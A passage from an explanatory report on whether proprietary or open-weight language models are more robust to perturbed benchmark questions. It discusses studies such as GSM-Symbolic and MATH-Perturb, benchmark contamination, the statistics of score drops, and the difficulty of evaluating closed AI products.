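| Llama 2 7B (open-weight) | 40% | 29% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B (open-weight) | 78% | 30% | 62% |
| Mixtral 8x22B (open-weight) | 73% | 16% | 78% |

Several pairs of models have similar clean scores but very different altered scores. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Mixtral 8x22B were one point apart on clean scores and 44 points apart on altered scores. The proprietary Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a clean score 2 points higher than GPT-4o's, but its altered score was 18 points lower. GPT-3.5 Turbo also did much worse than the open-weight Llama 3 8B, whose score fell from 64% to 26%.

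Sánchez Salido and colleagues report that models with higher clean accuracy tended to have smaller relative drops. On MMLU, the correlation was −0.47 in English, which was not quite statistically significant, and −0.59 in Spanish. On the private questions, it was −0.60 in English and −0.78 in Spanish. They conclude that clean accuracy is related to robustness but does not predict it reliably.

The direction of this relationship depends on which score we use. With absolute drops, the correlations on MMLU become +0.24 in English and +0.30 in Spanish. With only 16 models, neither is clearly different from zero, but neither supports the idea that stronger models lose less.

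#### Do small drops point to better architecture?

Sánchez Salido and colleagues found that the newest proprietary models and DeepSeek-R1 tended to have the smallest drops, while some large models had big drops. They infer that advanced architectures and training strategies matter more for robust reasoning than size does.

The results support part of this. Large models such as Mixtral 8x22B did very badly, so size alone is not enough. But the study did not vary architecture or training while keeping other things constant, and the developers of the proprietary models have not published the models' sizes or full designs. A small drop therefore can't show which feature of a model was responsible.

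DeepSeek-R1 70B is evidence against architecture as the explanation. DeepSeek made it by training a Llama 70B model on the outputs of its much larger R1 model, so it has essentially the same architecture as Llama 3 70B, but its relative drop was 17% compared with Llama's 62%. The extra training and the reasoning the model learned to do before answering are more likely causes. O3-mini, the other model in the study designed to reason first, also had a small drop.

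DeepSeek-R1's clean scores may also be too low. In elementary mathematics, its accuracy on the English MMLU questions rose from about 41% to 73% when the researchers replaced the correct option. It also improved in high-school mathematics and physics. There is no obvious reason why removing the right answer would improve a model's arithmetic, so the more likely explanation is a problem with how the model answered the original questions or how the researchers read its answers.

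The private exam questions have a similar anomaly. DeepSeek-R1 got 77% of the original questions right in Spanish but only 60% in the English translation, while no other model's scores differed by more than 4 points between the languages. The study's smallest drop, 10%, comes from that English version.

Llama 2 7B also fits the inference poorly. It was small and old, but its relative drop on MMLU in English was the third smallest. By absolute drop or log-odds, it was the most robust of all 16 models. But it started with few correct answers to lose, and it ended only 4 points above the guessing rate.

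### Robustness among proprietary agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton University, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents. It shows how much proprietary models differ from one another, but it includes no open-weight models, so it can't show whether proprietary agents are more robust than open-weight ones.

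The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and handling files, and on 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. They define robustness as:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions, with a maximum of 1

This is 1 minus the relative drop, except that improvements count as no change. They calculate it for three kinds of change and average the results:

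- faults: tools and connections fail with a probability of 20%
- environment: the tools use different names or data formats
- prompt: GPT-4o rewrites the instructions in five ways

Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with faults and changes to the environment. They differed much more in how they handled rewritten instructions, and the latest models were generally only modestly better. Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* page lists 12 agents, whose robustness to rewritten instructions ranges from 0.60 to 0.94.

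The researchers' published scores only partly support their description of robustness as independent of raw capability. On GAIA, the correlation between an agent's accuracy and its robustness to rewritten instructions is 0.57. On Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, which lists 13 agents, it is 0.09.

As expected, dividing by normal accuracy can make a less accurate agent look less robust even when it loses fewer points. One GAIA agent has an accuracy of 74.7% and a prompt score of 0.94, so it lost about 4.5 points. Another has an accuracy of 22.0% and a lower prompt score of 0.84, but it lost only about 3.5 points.

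Capping the score at 1 adds a further bias because it makes random variation look like fragility. If the instructions had no effect on an agent but chance made the ratio vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, its average score would be 0.96 instead of 1. The same noise in accuracy changes the ratio more when normal accuracy is low, so this bias lowers weaker agents' scores more.

### Comparisons with small open models

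Other studies compare commercial models with open-weight ones that are far less capable. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, tested GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash alongside five open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They added one word to the end of each of 900 questions, and the word was either polite, unrelated (such as "banana") or insulting.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with an unrelated word | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop |
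|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (proprietary) | 64.7% | 60.3% | 4.4 | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (proprietary) | 59.1% | 45.9% | 13.2 | 22.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.9% | 30.4% | 3.5 | 10.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7% | 25.1% | 3.6 | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 26.0% | 19.5% | 6.5 | 25.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.4% | 15.7% | 8.7 | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1% | 10.0% | 1.1 | 10.0% |

The two proprietary models had very different results. GPT-5-nano had the smallest relative drop, while Gemini lost more points than any other model. GPT-5-nano's advantage depends on how the drop is measured, because it lost more points than Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, and its log-odds also fell slightly further.

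Shimgekar and colleagues got these results while limiting each model's answer to one token (a word or part of a word). This unusual restriction kept the models from writing out their working on arithmetic problems. When the researchers let them answer freely, the effects of the added words were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. The large drops are therefore weak evidence of how a stray word would affect the models in ordinary use.

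In *Benchmarking MLLM-based Web Understanding*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used website screenshots, some with altered colours, button labels or layouts, to test 11 models that process images as well as text. They concluded that closed models outperformed open ones, especially on safety tasks. This conclusion covers reasoning and safety as well as robustness, so it is mostly about which models score higher. Their robustness score is 100 minus three times the absolute drop, with a minimum of zero, and does not adjust for different baselines.

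### Could size and release date explain the differences?

In all three studies that report separate results for proprietary and open-weight models, the two groups' ranges of results overlap. The proprietary models differ from one another about as much as they differ from the open-weight ones.

| Study | Measure | Proprietary models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | Average largest drop | 2.6 and 5.1 points | 3.6 to 11.5 points |
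| Sánchez Salido and colleagues | Relative drop on MMLU in English | 27% to 86% | 17% to 91% |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | Relative drop from an unrelated word | 7% and 22% | 10% to 36% |

The proprietary models do better on average, but in most of these comparisons they are also more accurate, newer or larger. In the results from Sánchez Salido and colleagues, the average relative drop was 47% for the proprietary models and 61% for the open-weight ones, while average clean accuracy was 81% and 59% respectively. A straight line fitted to all 16 models predicts a 14-point difference in relative drop from clean accuracy alone, almost exactly the observed difference. If we estimate the slope only from differences within each group, so that the gap between groups can't influence it, the prediction is still 13 points. This leaves very little of the difference for access to the weights to explain,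 although a line fitted to so few models is uncertain.

In the same study, the relative drop shrank with each newer OpenAI model, even though all four are proprietary. It was 86% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 37% for GPT-4 Turbo, 31% for GPT-4o and 27% for o3-mini. Clean accuracy also rose with each model, from 66% to 89%, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from greater robustness.

Size and date vary among the open-weight models in *Brittlebench* too. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B came out together, and the smaller one lost twice as many points. Llama 3.3 70B is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B but about five months newer, and it lost 4.2 points on average, compared with 5.7 for the older model. But size doesn't always help. Qwen 3 8B lost more than Qwen 3 4B.

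The two proprietary models were the newest in that study. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, came out about seven months after Qwen 3 and almost a year after Llama 3.3. Its size is undisclosed, but the largest open-weight models tested had only 70 billion parameters, and much larger open-weight models were already available. The difference in padding is the best sign of a distinct advantage for proprietary models, because it remains when Claude is matched with an open-weight model on clean accuracy. That difference could still come from newer training methods or from software that cleans up the prompt before the model receives it.

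Xu and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 5 against the open-weight Kimi-K3 is still the closest thing to a fair comparison of strong models from 2026. Claude did better on the altered tasks, but the test was too small to rule out chance.

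## When does a drop not mean weak robustness?

A model can lose accuracy on an altered benchmark without being sensitive to the alteration. The altered questions may be harder than the originals, or they may have more than one reasonable answer. The original score may have been too high because the model had seen the questions in training. The drop may also be due to chance. Any of these can affect one model more than another, making a proprietary and an open-weight model look unequally robust. Researchers have debated all four for GSM-Symbolic, a widely discussed benchmark.

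### The GSM-Symbolic experiment

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) investigated whether language models reason through arithmetic problems or reproduce patterns from their training data. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, then filled each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions that need the same steps as the originals.

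They tested 25 models, 21 of them open-weight and four from OpenAI. All but three scored lower on the new questions than on the 100 originals. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (proprietary) | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o (proprietary) | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o mini (proprietary) | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
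| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |

Changing the names and numbers lowered most of these models' scores by only a few points, and changing the numbers lowered them more than changing the names. The large drops came on GSM-NoOp, a further set of questions to which the researchers added a clause that shouldn't affect the answer. In one of them, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

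GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% when the questions contained irrelevant clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as a sign that the models of the time could not reason logically and were imitating the reasoning steps in their training data.

GPT-4o's higher baseline could account for most of the advantage in ignoring irrelevant information that the table seems to show for proprietary models. GPT-4o lost 32 points when the clause was added and Llama 3 8B lost 56, but their log-odds fell by similar amounts, 2.4 and 2.6.

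### Harder questions

A perturbation is supposed to leave the difficulty unchanged, but new numbers can make the arithmetic harder. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) identifies this problem in the template that the original study prints as its example. The original question has 62 toys, including 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and the answer is that the other 14 are bouncy balls. The template picks a total between 100 and 500 and a number of bouncy balls between 85 and 200, so it can never produce the original question.

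To estimate the effect of larger numbers, the critics measured how accurately two small models add numbers of different lengths. They calculated that Phi-3.5 mini would get all three operations in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% of the time with smaller numbers like the original ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points. The calculation covers a single template, so it shows that larger numbers could matter for some models, but not how much they lowered scores overall.

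*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) later found that the shift occurs across the whole set. It compared the whole numbers in the new questions with those in the originals and found a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.12. This means that, at the value where the two distributions differ most, the share of numbers up to that value is 12 percentage points higher in the original questions than in the new ones.

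Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this objection but judged that the numbers stayed within the range that models handle well. When they checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's written solutions, 98.9% were correct for the original questions and 98.3% for the new ones. This small difference grows with the number of calculations, because a single error makes the final answer wrong. If a question takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, or 2.3 points. Gemma 2 9B's score fell 7.9 points, so on this assumption arithmetic errors explain less than a third of the drop.

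Even a little extra difficulty can distort a comparison, because it lowers the score of a model with middling accuracy more than that of a very accurate one. A tester can avoid the problem by drawing new numbers from a range that includes the original ones, or by having the models write short programs that do the calculations.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also deliberately made some questions harder. In one about the cost of a phone call, they added a further price change after 25 minutes and then a discount on large bills. With two extra conditions per question, GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 88.0% and Gemma 2 27B from 88.3% to 63.4%. The researchers thought this accelerating decline supported their view that models match patterns. Ivanova and colleagues replied that each added step is another chance to make an arithmetic error, even when the model has understood the problem. Because of the extra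 conditions, these results measure skill at longer problems and can't show how stable a model is when the difficulty stays the same.

### A new surface or a new solution method

Changing the numbers in a problem can make the sums longer, but it can also make the original method fail. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests these two kinds of change separately. It starts from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem, one that could be solved in the same way as the original and one that looked almost the same but needed a different and harder method. Both versions had new answers, so a model could not succeed by repeating a memorised one.

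In one original problem, the task is to find the chance that three people picked at random from ten around a table sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the version that needs a new method, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this version to the original problem and answered 1/12.

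| Model | Original | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (proprietary) | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o (proprietary) | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (proprietary) | 57.0% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 26.2% | 28.7% | 14.3% |

Across all 18 models in the study, the average drop was 2.5 points when the old method still worked and 19.9 points when it didn't. Only the smaller drop measures robustness as this report defines it. The larger one can include both cases where a model lacks the skill to solve the harder problem and cases where it applies the old method without checking that it still fits.

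Huang and colleagues tried to separate these by reading 20 wrong answers from each of two models, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorised methods. These counts are too small to say that the models differ. For both models, most errors had other causes, such as slips in calculation or missed cases.

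### Ambiguous questions

The added clauses in GSM-NoOp raise a different problem, because people usually mention a fact when it matters. A model that takes the small kiwis into account may be making a reasonable guess about what the questioner wants. Another GSM-NoOp question asks how much more 10 loaves of sourdough cost than 10 muffins, "if we plan to donate" some of each. The researchers' answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably think the condition is there for a purpose.

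An independent replication in 2026 tested this explanation. The original GSM-NoOp questions were not public, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write a clause meant to be irrelevant for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, which gave 945 usable questions. They then asked GPT-5.5 to judge whether each clause was irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 to be irrelevant. In one of these, four of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls, which changes no totals. In one of the rejected clauses, officials had later reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and counted them as two-pointers.

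When GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the full set of questions, their scores dropped about as much as in the original study. On the 117 questions that passed the audit, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. According to the replication, most of the original drop therefore came from models treating the added information as possibly relevant.

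The audit was uncertain. Claude Opus accepted 36% of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 accepted 12% of the same set. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drops were close to zero with either auditor's selection, so the main result doesn't depend on which one the researchers used. Human judges would still be a better check, because both auditors are language models and may have kept the clauses that language models easily ignore, while discarding others that people would consider irrelevant.

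The researchers list other limitations. Their clauses came from a language model and may differ from the original clauses, whose origin and quality checks are unknown. They used a fifth of the GSM-Symbolic questions, and they could not set every model's temperature to zero. With only 117 questions, they could rule out a drop of 30 points but not one of 2 or 3.

The main limitation for comparing proprietary and open-weight models is that all three models were proprietary. Some evidence suggests that ambiguity doesn't fully explain the drops of small open-weight models. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight worked examples in which the correct solution ignored an irrelevant clause. These examples should have made clear that such clauses were to be ignored, but Llama 3 8B did no better with them and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Gemma 2 27B's fall to 30.0% could therefore reflect real difficulty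 in ignoring information, a reasonable reading of unclear questions, or both.

### Clean scores inflated by contamination

Contamination raises a model's score on the original questions. If the altered questions have new answers, memorised answers no longer help, and accuracy falls to the model's real level.

Suppose O's true accuracy is 51% on both versions of a test. It has memorised the answers to 18.4% of the original questions, so it gets all of those right, along with 51% of the rest. Its clean accuracy is then 18.4% + 0.51 × 81.6%, or 60%. On the altered version it scores 51%. This is the same 9-point drop as in the invented example, but the alteration hasn't made any question harder for O.

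The size of this effect depends on the alteration. A typo leaves the answer unchanged, and a model may still recognise a memorised question with a letter missing. It would then score too high on both versions, so memorisation could hide a weakness instead of creating the appearance of one.

MATH-Perturb provides a way to see the effect, because 164 of its problems come from the part of MATH that developers can use for training and 115 from the part reserved for testing. We can calculate the average change in accuracy for each part when the numbers change but the method still works:

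| Models | Problems from the training part | Problems from the test part |
|---|---|---|
| Nine proprietary models | −2.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Nine open-weight models | −5.8 points | +1.2 points |

On problems from the training part, the open-weight models lost more than twice as many points as the proprietary ones, but on problems from the test part they lost nothing on average. Familiarity with the original problems explains this pattern better than weak robustness to new numbers does. MetaMath 13B is the extreme case, falling from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training part and rising from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test part. Without it, the open-weight models' average loss on the training part is 3.4 points, not far from that of the proprietary models. These open-weight models are small and old, and several specialise in mathematics, so the figures don't describe open-weight models in general.

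#### Why neither kind of model can be cleared

Developers try to remove benchmark questions from their training data, usually by searching for matching strings of words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works for Olmo 3, one of the few models whose training data is public. They searched all of its fine-tuning data and 1% of the data from earlier training. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark that Olmo 3's developers used to evaluate it. They also found text with the same meaning in different words, which a search for matching strings would miss, for 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming benchmark. They found no copies of either kind for MuSR.

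The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark's questions. On some benchmarks, its performance improved by about 20%, both on the questions it had been trained on and on the rest. It usually did no better on related benchmarks. This training teaches a model the style of a test, so it also raises the score on new questions written in that style. That makes contamination harder to detect, and the absence of a drop on altered questions doesn't prove that a clean score is free from it.

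A developer could also contaminate a model on purpose. *Gaperon* (2025) reports an experiment in which the developers of a French-English model with 8 billion parameters added benchmark questions to the last stage of training. This raised the model's average score to the level of leading models. It also raised some scores on benchmarks the developers had left out, by as much as 17 points on a test of medical knowledge, and lowered none. The experiment shows that a heavily contaminated model can have a competitive average score, and that scores on other benchmarks won't necessarily expose the contamination. The paper stresses that this doesn't imply that the leading models cheated.

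Outsiders could search Olmo 3's training data only because its developers published it. They can't do this for P or most open-weight models. Spiesberger and colleagues add that even the results of fine-tuning a closed model on benchmark questions would be hard to interpret, because the model might already have been trained on them.

### Do private benchmarks tell a different story?

Developers can't easily train on secret questions, so a model with inflated public scores should do relatively worse on private tests. In *How far behind are open models?*, Ihle and a co-author (2026) compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones. They set a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 points apart, and measured how long it took an open model to reach each threshold after the first closed model did. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to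 6 months behind on the public ones.

Ihle and a co-author suggest that developers of open-weight models filter less benchmark data out of their training data, train towards the tests, or both. If so, open-weight models' clean scores on public benchmarks are more inflated than those of proprietary models, and open-weight models will tend to lose more points when testers change the questions and answers.

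But the two sets of benchmarks differ in more than secrecy. All three benchmarks that the study classes as reasoning tests are private, so a real weakness in reasoning would produce the same pattern. Developers reported many of the public benchmark scores, under varying conditions. According to the study's appendix, some private benchmarks are also less private for closed models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. Testers of the ARC-AGI puzzles send the questions to commercial services, which gives the developers of closed models a chance to see them. Both problems could make closed models look further ahead than they are, as could poor hosting of open models by outside companies.

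In the newsletter Interconnects in April 2026, Nathan Lambert described open models as very far behind on a few unusual tests, such as ARC-AGI-2 and the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, but unexpectedly strong on many others. His observation is only partly independent of the comparison by Ihle and a co-author, because both tests are among the eight private benchmarks in that comparison.

Benchmarks with a public and a private half allow a fairer comparison, because both halves test the same kind of task. Two recent ones show no sign of the expected pattern. In *GIM* (2026), whose tasks combine several mental abilities, 47 model configurations had almost the same estimated ability on both halves (correlation about 0.97), and none did much better on the public half.

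*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models did better on the public tasks, and the gap was largest for proprietary models. The gap averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source ones. Kimi K2.5 was the only model to do better on the private tasks, by 0.8 points. The paper treats these gaps as a reason to look more closely, not as evidence of contamination, because it compares few models and the groups are uneven in size.

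A new benchmark may also come out too late to have entered the training data of the models it tests. Scores on its two halves would then agree even if the same models had seen many questions from older benchmarks. GIM and MCP-Atlas therefore weaken the case that open-weight models are generally more contaminated, but they can't show whether this is true for GSM8K or MMLU, whose questions have been public for years.

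### Could the drop be luck?

A score on 100 questions is imprecise. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly, its score will fall within about 8 points of 80% in 95% of runs. In GSM-Symbolic, the scores on the altered questions come from 5,000 answers, but each clean score comes from only 100.

Ivanova and colleagues tested whether the drops from new names and numbers were larger than chance would explain. At the usual 5% level, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, and one, Llama 3 8B before instruction tuning, did significantly better. All 25 did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp. When the researchers compared groups of seven models from different families, they found weak evidence of a general decline with new names and numbers.

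Two of those four individual results may come from errors in the published table. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B have the same score on the new questions, 74.6%, although their clean scores were 61% and 74%. Gemma 7B, one of the three models that seemed to get worse, also has the same score as its instruction-tuned version, 25.6%. The standard deviations are identical too, which makes a chance tie less likely.

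Ivanova and colleagues had only overall scores, so they couldn't compare results on each new question with results on its original. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a true reasoner who solves a problem once should solve it every time the names change, so any variation is informative. This is a defensible standard for judging reasoning, but it doesn't establish whether one model's drop is larger than another's.

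#### A mixed-effects model

Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the open-weight models again and recorded every answer. They analysed these with a mixed-effects model, a type of regression for data that fall into groups. Here, each template and its variants form a group. A model that misreads one phrase in a template may fail all 50 variants, and this should count as one weakness rather than 50 independent failures. For each language model, the researchers fitted:

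log-odds of a correct answer = constant + level of the template + variant effect × V

V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new one. Each template's level is a "random effect", so some templates can be easier than others. The variant effect is a "fixed effect", so it is the same for all templates. As with the typos in the Rasch example, the same shift in log-odds lowers accuracy by more percentage points on some templates than on others.

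To measure how certain each estimate was, the researchers refitted the model 2,000 times, each time on templates drawn at random with repeats allowed. They counted an effect as significant if no more than 2.5% of the usable results fell on the opposite side of zero from the rest.

Eight of the 20 models had a significant variant effect. With 20 tests at the 5% level, we would expect about one by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain all eight. But the researchers counted these eight before correcting for the number of tests, and there is no clear evidence of an effect in the other 12.

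Długosz and colleagues then added the size of the numbers in each question to the regression, measured as the sum of their base-10 logarithms, so 10 counts as 1 and 100 as 2. Larger numbers were associated with lower accuracy for four of the eight models. With number size included, the variant effect was no longer significant for half of the eight models. This supports the large-number explanation but doesn't prove it, because an effect can lose significance either by shrinking or because the estimate has become less precise.

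Długosz and colleagues also tested the eight models with four other prompt formats. Five models no longer showed a significant variant effect in any of these formats. For Phi-2, the effect persisted when it wrote its solution in ordinary language but disappeared when it wrote a program to do the calculations, which points to weak arithmetic. Number size had little effect on two of the five, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, and the researchers could explain their original variant effect only by patterns learned in training.

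All the models in this re-evaluation are old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters. The researchers left out the proprietary models and did not test irrelevant clauses. They also fitted a separate regression for each model, so their results can't show whether one model is more robust than another. A significant drop for O and a non-significant one for P would not show that P is more robust, because the two drops might be almost the same size. To compare P and O, a tester would put both in one regression and estimate how much the variant effect differs between them.

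#### The margin of error for P and O

To estimate how much chance could affect the comparison between P and O, suppose each model answered 500 questions in both versions. P fell from 90% to 81% and O from 60% to 51%, so both dropped by 9 percentage points.

If we treat the four scores as independent, the variance of this difference is the sum of accuracy × error rate for each score, divided by the number of questions:

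(0.090 + 0.154 + 0.240 + 0.250) / 500 = 0.00147

The square root is 0.038, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 7.5 points. O's true drop could be 7 points larger or smaller than P's.

This margin is too wide because the scores are not independent. Each model answered two versions of the same questions, and most of its results will be the same both times. We can use this if we know how many results changed. Suppose 2% of P's went from wrong to right and 11% from right to wrong, which gives the 9-point drop. For O, suppose the figures are 6% and 15%. The variance for each model is then the share of results that changed minus the square of the drop:

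- P: 0.13 − 0.0081 = 0.122
- O: 0.21 − 0.0081 = 0.202

Adding these and dividing by 500 gives 0.00065, and the margin shrinks to about 5 points. This improvement takes no extra questions, but it requires keeping the result for each question instead of just the totals. If both models tend to get the same questions wrong, comparing P and O question by question will narrow the margin further.

Reaching a margin of 2 points would take about 3,100 questions. Adding more versions of the same 500 questions with different typos would help less, because it averages out the random variation from the typos but not from the choice of questions. With 100 questions, the number of templates in GSM-Symbolic, the paired margin would be about 11 points.

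## Is the comparison between two models or two products?

A tester who compares a proprietary model with an open-weight one is often comparing a product with a bare language model. The product may rewrite the question, search the web or block the answer, and the tester sees only the final text. An open-weight model run by another company may also have unknown software around it. Any of these additions can cause a difference in robustness.

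### What a product can add to a model

Michaelov and colleagues list many components that a closed system may contain besides its main language model. The table shows how some of these components, and an input-cleaning step, could affect the two scores.

| Component | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling corrector | Little change | Rises |
| Web search | Rises if the answers are online | Rises less if the altered questions have new answers |
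| Calculator | Rises on arithmetic | Rises more if the new numbers are larger |
| Safety filter | Falls if it blocks ordinary questions | Falls further if strange text triggers it |
| System prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| Hidden reasoning before the answer | Rises on many tasks | Rises on many tasks |

Suppose someone puts a spelling corrector in front of O, which scores 60% on clean questions and 51% on misspelled ones. If the corrector fully repairs two-thirds of the misspelled questions, O scores about 60% on those and 51% on the rest, or 57% overall. Its drop shrinks from 9 points to 3, although the language model hasn't changed. The corrector could also lower clean accuracy slightly by changing an unusual name or a line of code that was already correct.

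Web search can make a product look less robust. Many benchmarks are public, so the product might find the answer to an original question online but not to a version with new numbers.

Some products also contain a router that selects which of several models answers each question. For example, a product might combine a fast model that scores 80% on clean questions and 71% on misspelled ones with a slow model that scores 95% and 90%. The router sends 20% of clean questions to the slow model, but it sends 60% of misspelled ones there because typos make questions look harder. If the routing is otherwise unrelated to difficulty, the product scores 83.0% on clean questions and 82.4% on misspelled ones. The product loses 0.6 points, while the fast model loses 9 and the slow model loses 5.

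A component that helps equally with the clean and misspelled versions can still change the drop. In the Rasch example, typos lowered a model's score from 60% to 47.6%. If hidden reasoning adds 1.5 to the log-odds of both scores, they become 87.0% and 80.3%, and the drop falls from 12.4 points to 6.7. Effective robustness would adjust for this higher baseline but not for the spelling corrector, whose effect would look like robustness in the language model.

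Some products also keep a memory of past conversations. If a tester asks the original question and then the altered one from the same account, the first answer may influence the second. The tester should switch this memory off where possible.

### Three problems with closed models

Michaelov and colleagues identify three problems that limit what researchers can learn from closed models: versioning, credit assignment and information restriction.

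#### Versioning

Developers of closed models don't guarantee that a name will keep referring to the same system. Michaelov and colleagues counted three versions of GPT-4o, and they note that OpenAI has not always announced its changes to ChatGPT. The performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. OpenAI has since withdrawn the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

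A developer could largely solve this problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable time, and giving assurances that it does both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no developer that does all of this.

An update is especially harmful if it comes between the clean and altered halves of a robustness test, because the measured drop in score then includes the effect of the update. A tester can reduce this risk by asking the clean and altered questions in a random order. Repeating some of the clean questions at the end may reveal a change.

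#### Credit assignment

Even if the system never changed, an outsider could not tell how much of its behaviour comes from the language model. Michaelov and colleagues count the decoding strategy, the rule for choosing each word from the model's probabilities, among the less obvious influences. Developers generally don't state which rule they use. Most also hide their system prompts, although Anthropic publishes part of Claude's.

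Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way for an outsider to solve this problem. A developer could solve it by offering the language model on its own, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or by letting users control the other components.

#### Information restriction

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, but most closed systems return only text. Suppose a model that always chooses the most likely option gives the correct one a probability of 51% on one question and 99% on another. It gets both right, but a typo is much more likely to change the first answer. An evaluator who sees only the text can't tell which answer is less stable.

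Asking the model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem, because its stated confidence may not match the probabilities it calculated. A tester could instead ask the same question many times with some randomness and count how often the model gives each answer. This costs much more, and after 100 repetitions an estimate of 51% would still have a margin of error of about 10 points.

### Which conclusions can a closed model support?

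Michaelov and colleagues reach these verdicts for different research goals:

| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure a model's performance | Only if versioning is solved | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
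| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's inner workings | No | Sometimes, but it may also take training data or code |

Their checklist for researchers is stricter about robustness. It generally requires output probabilities for comparing models on anything beyond their ranking on a task, including robustness. A tester can calculate a drop or a flip rate from text alone, but the probabilities would help show whether a model with a small drop was close to getting many more answers wrong.

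One objection is that researchers have to use closed models if only those reach the highest performance. Michaelov and colleagues reply that reported scores alone are not a good reason to choose a closed model, because a claim of superior performance needs evidence that someone has dealt with the problems above. This rule is reasonable for someone who could use either kind of model, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how robust the most capable systems are. That researcher has to test the closed systems and accept that the results apply to particular versions on particular dates.

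Another objection is that large open-weight models are expensive and difficult to run. Michaelov and colleagues answer that companies now host them cheaply, and that public research facilities in the United States and Europe give free access to the internal states of widely used models. They say these services solve the versioning problem, but recent tests of commercial hosts cast doubt on this.

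### When the product is the right thing to test

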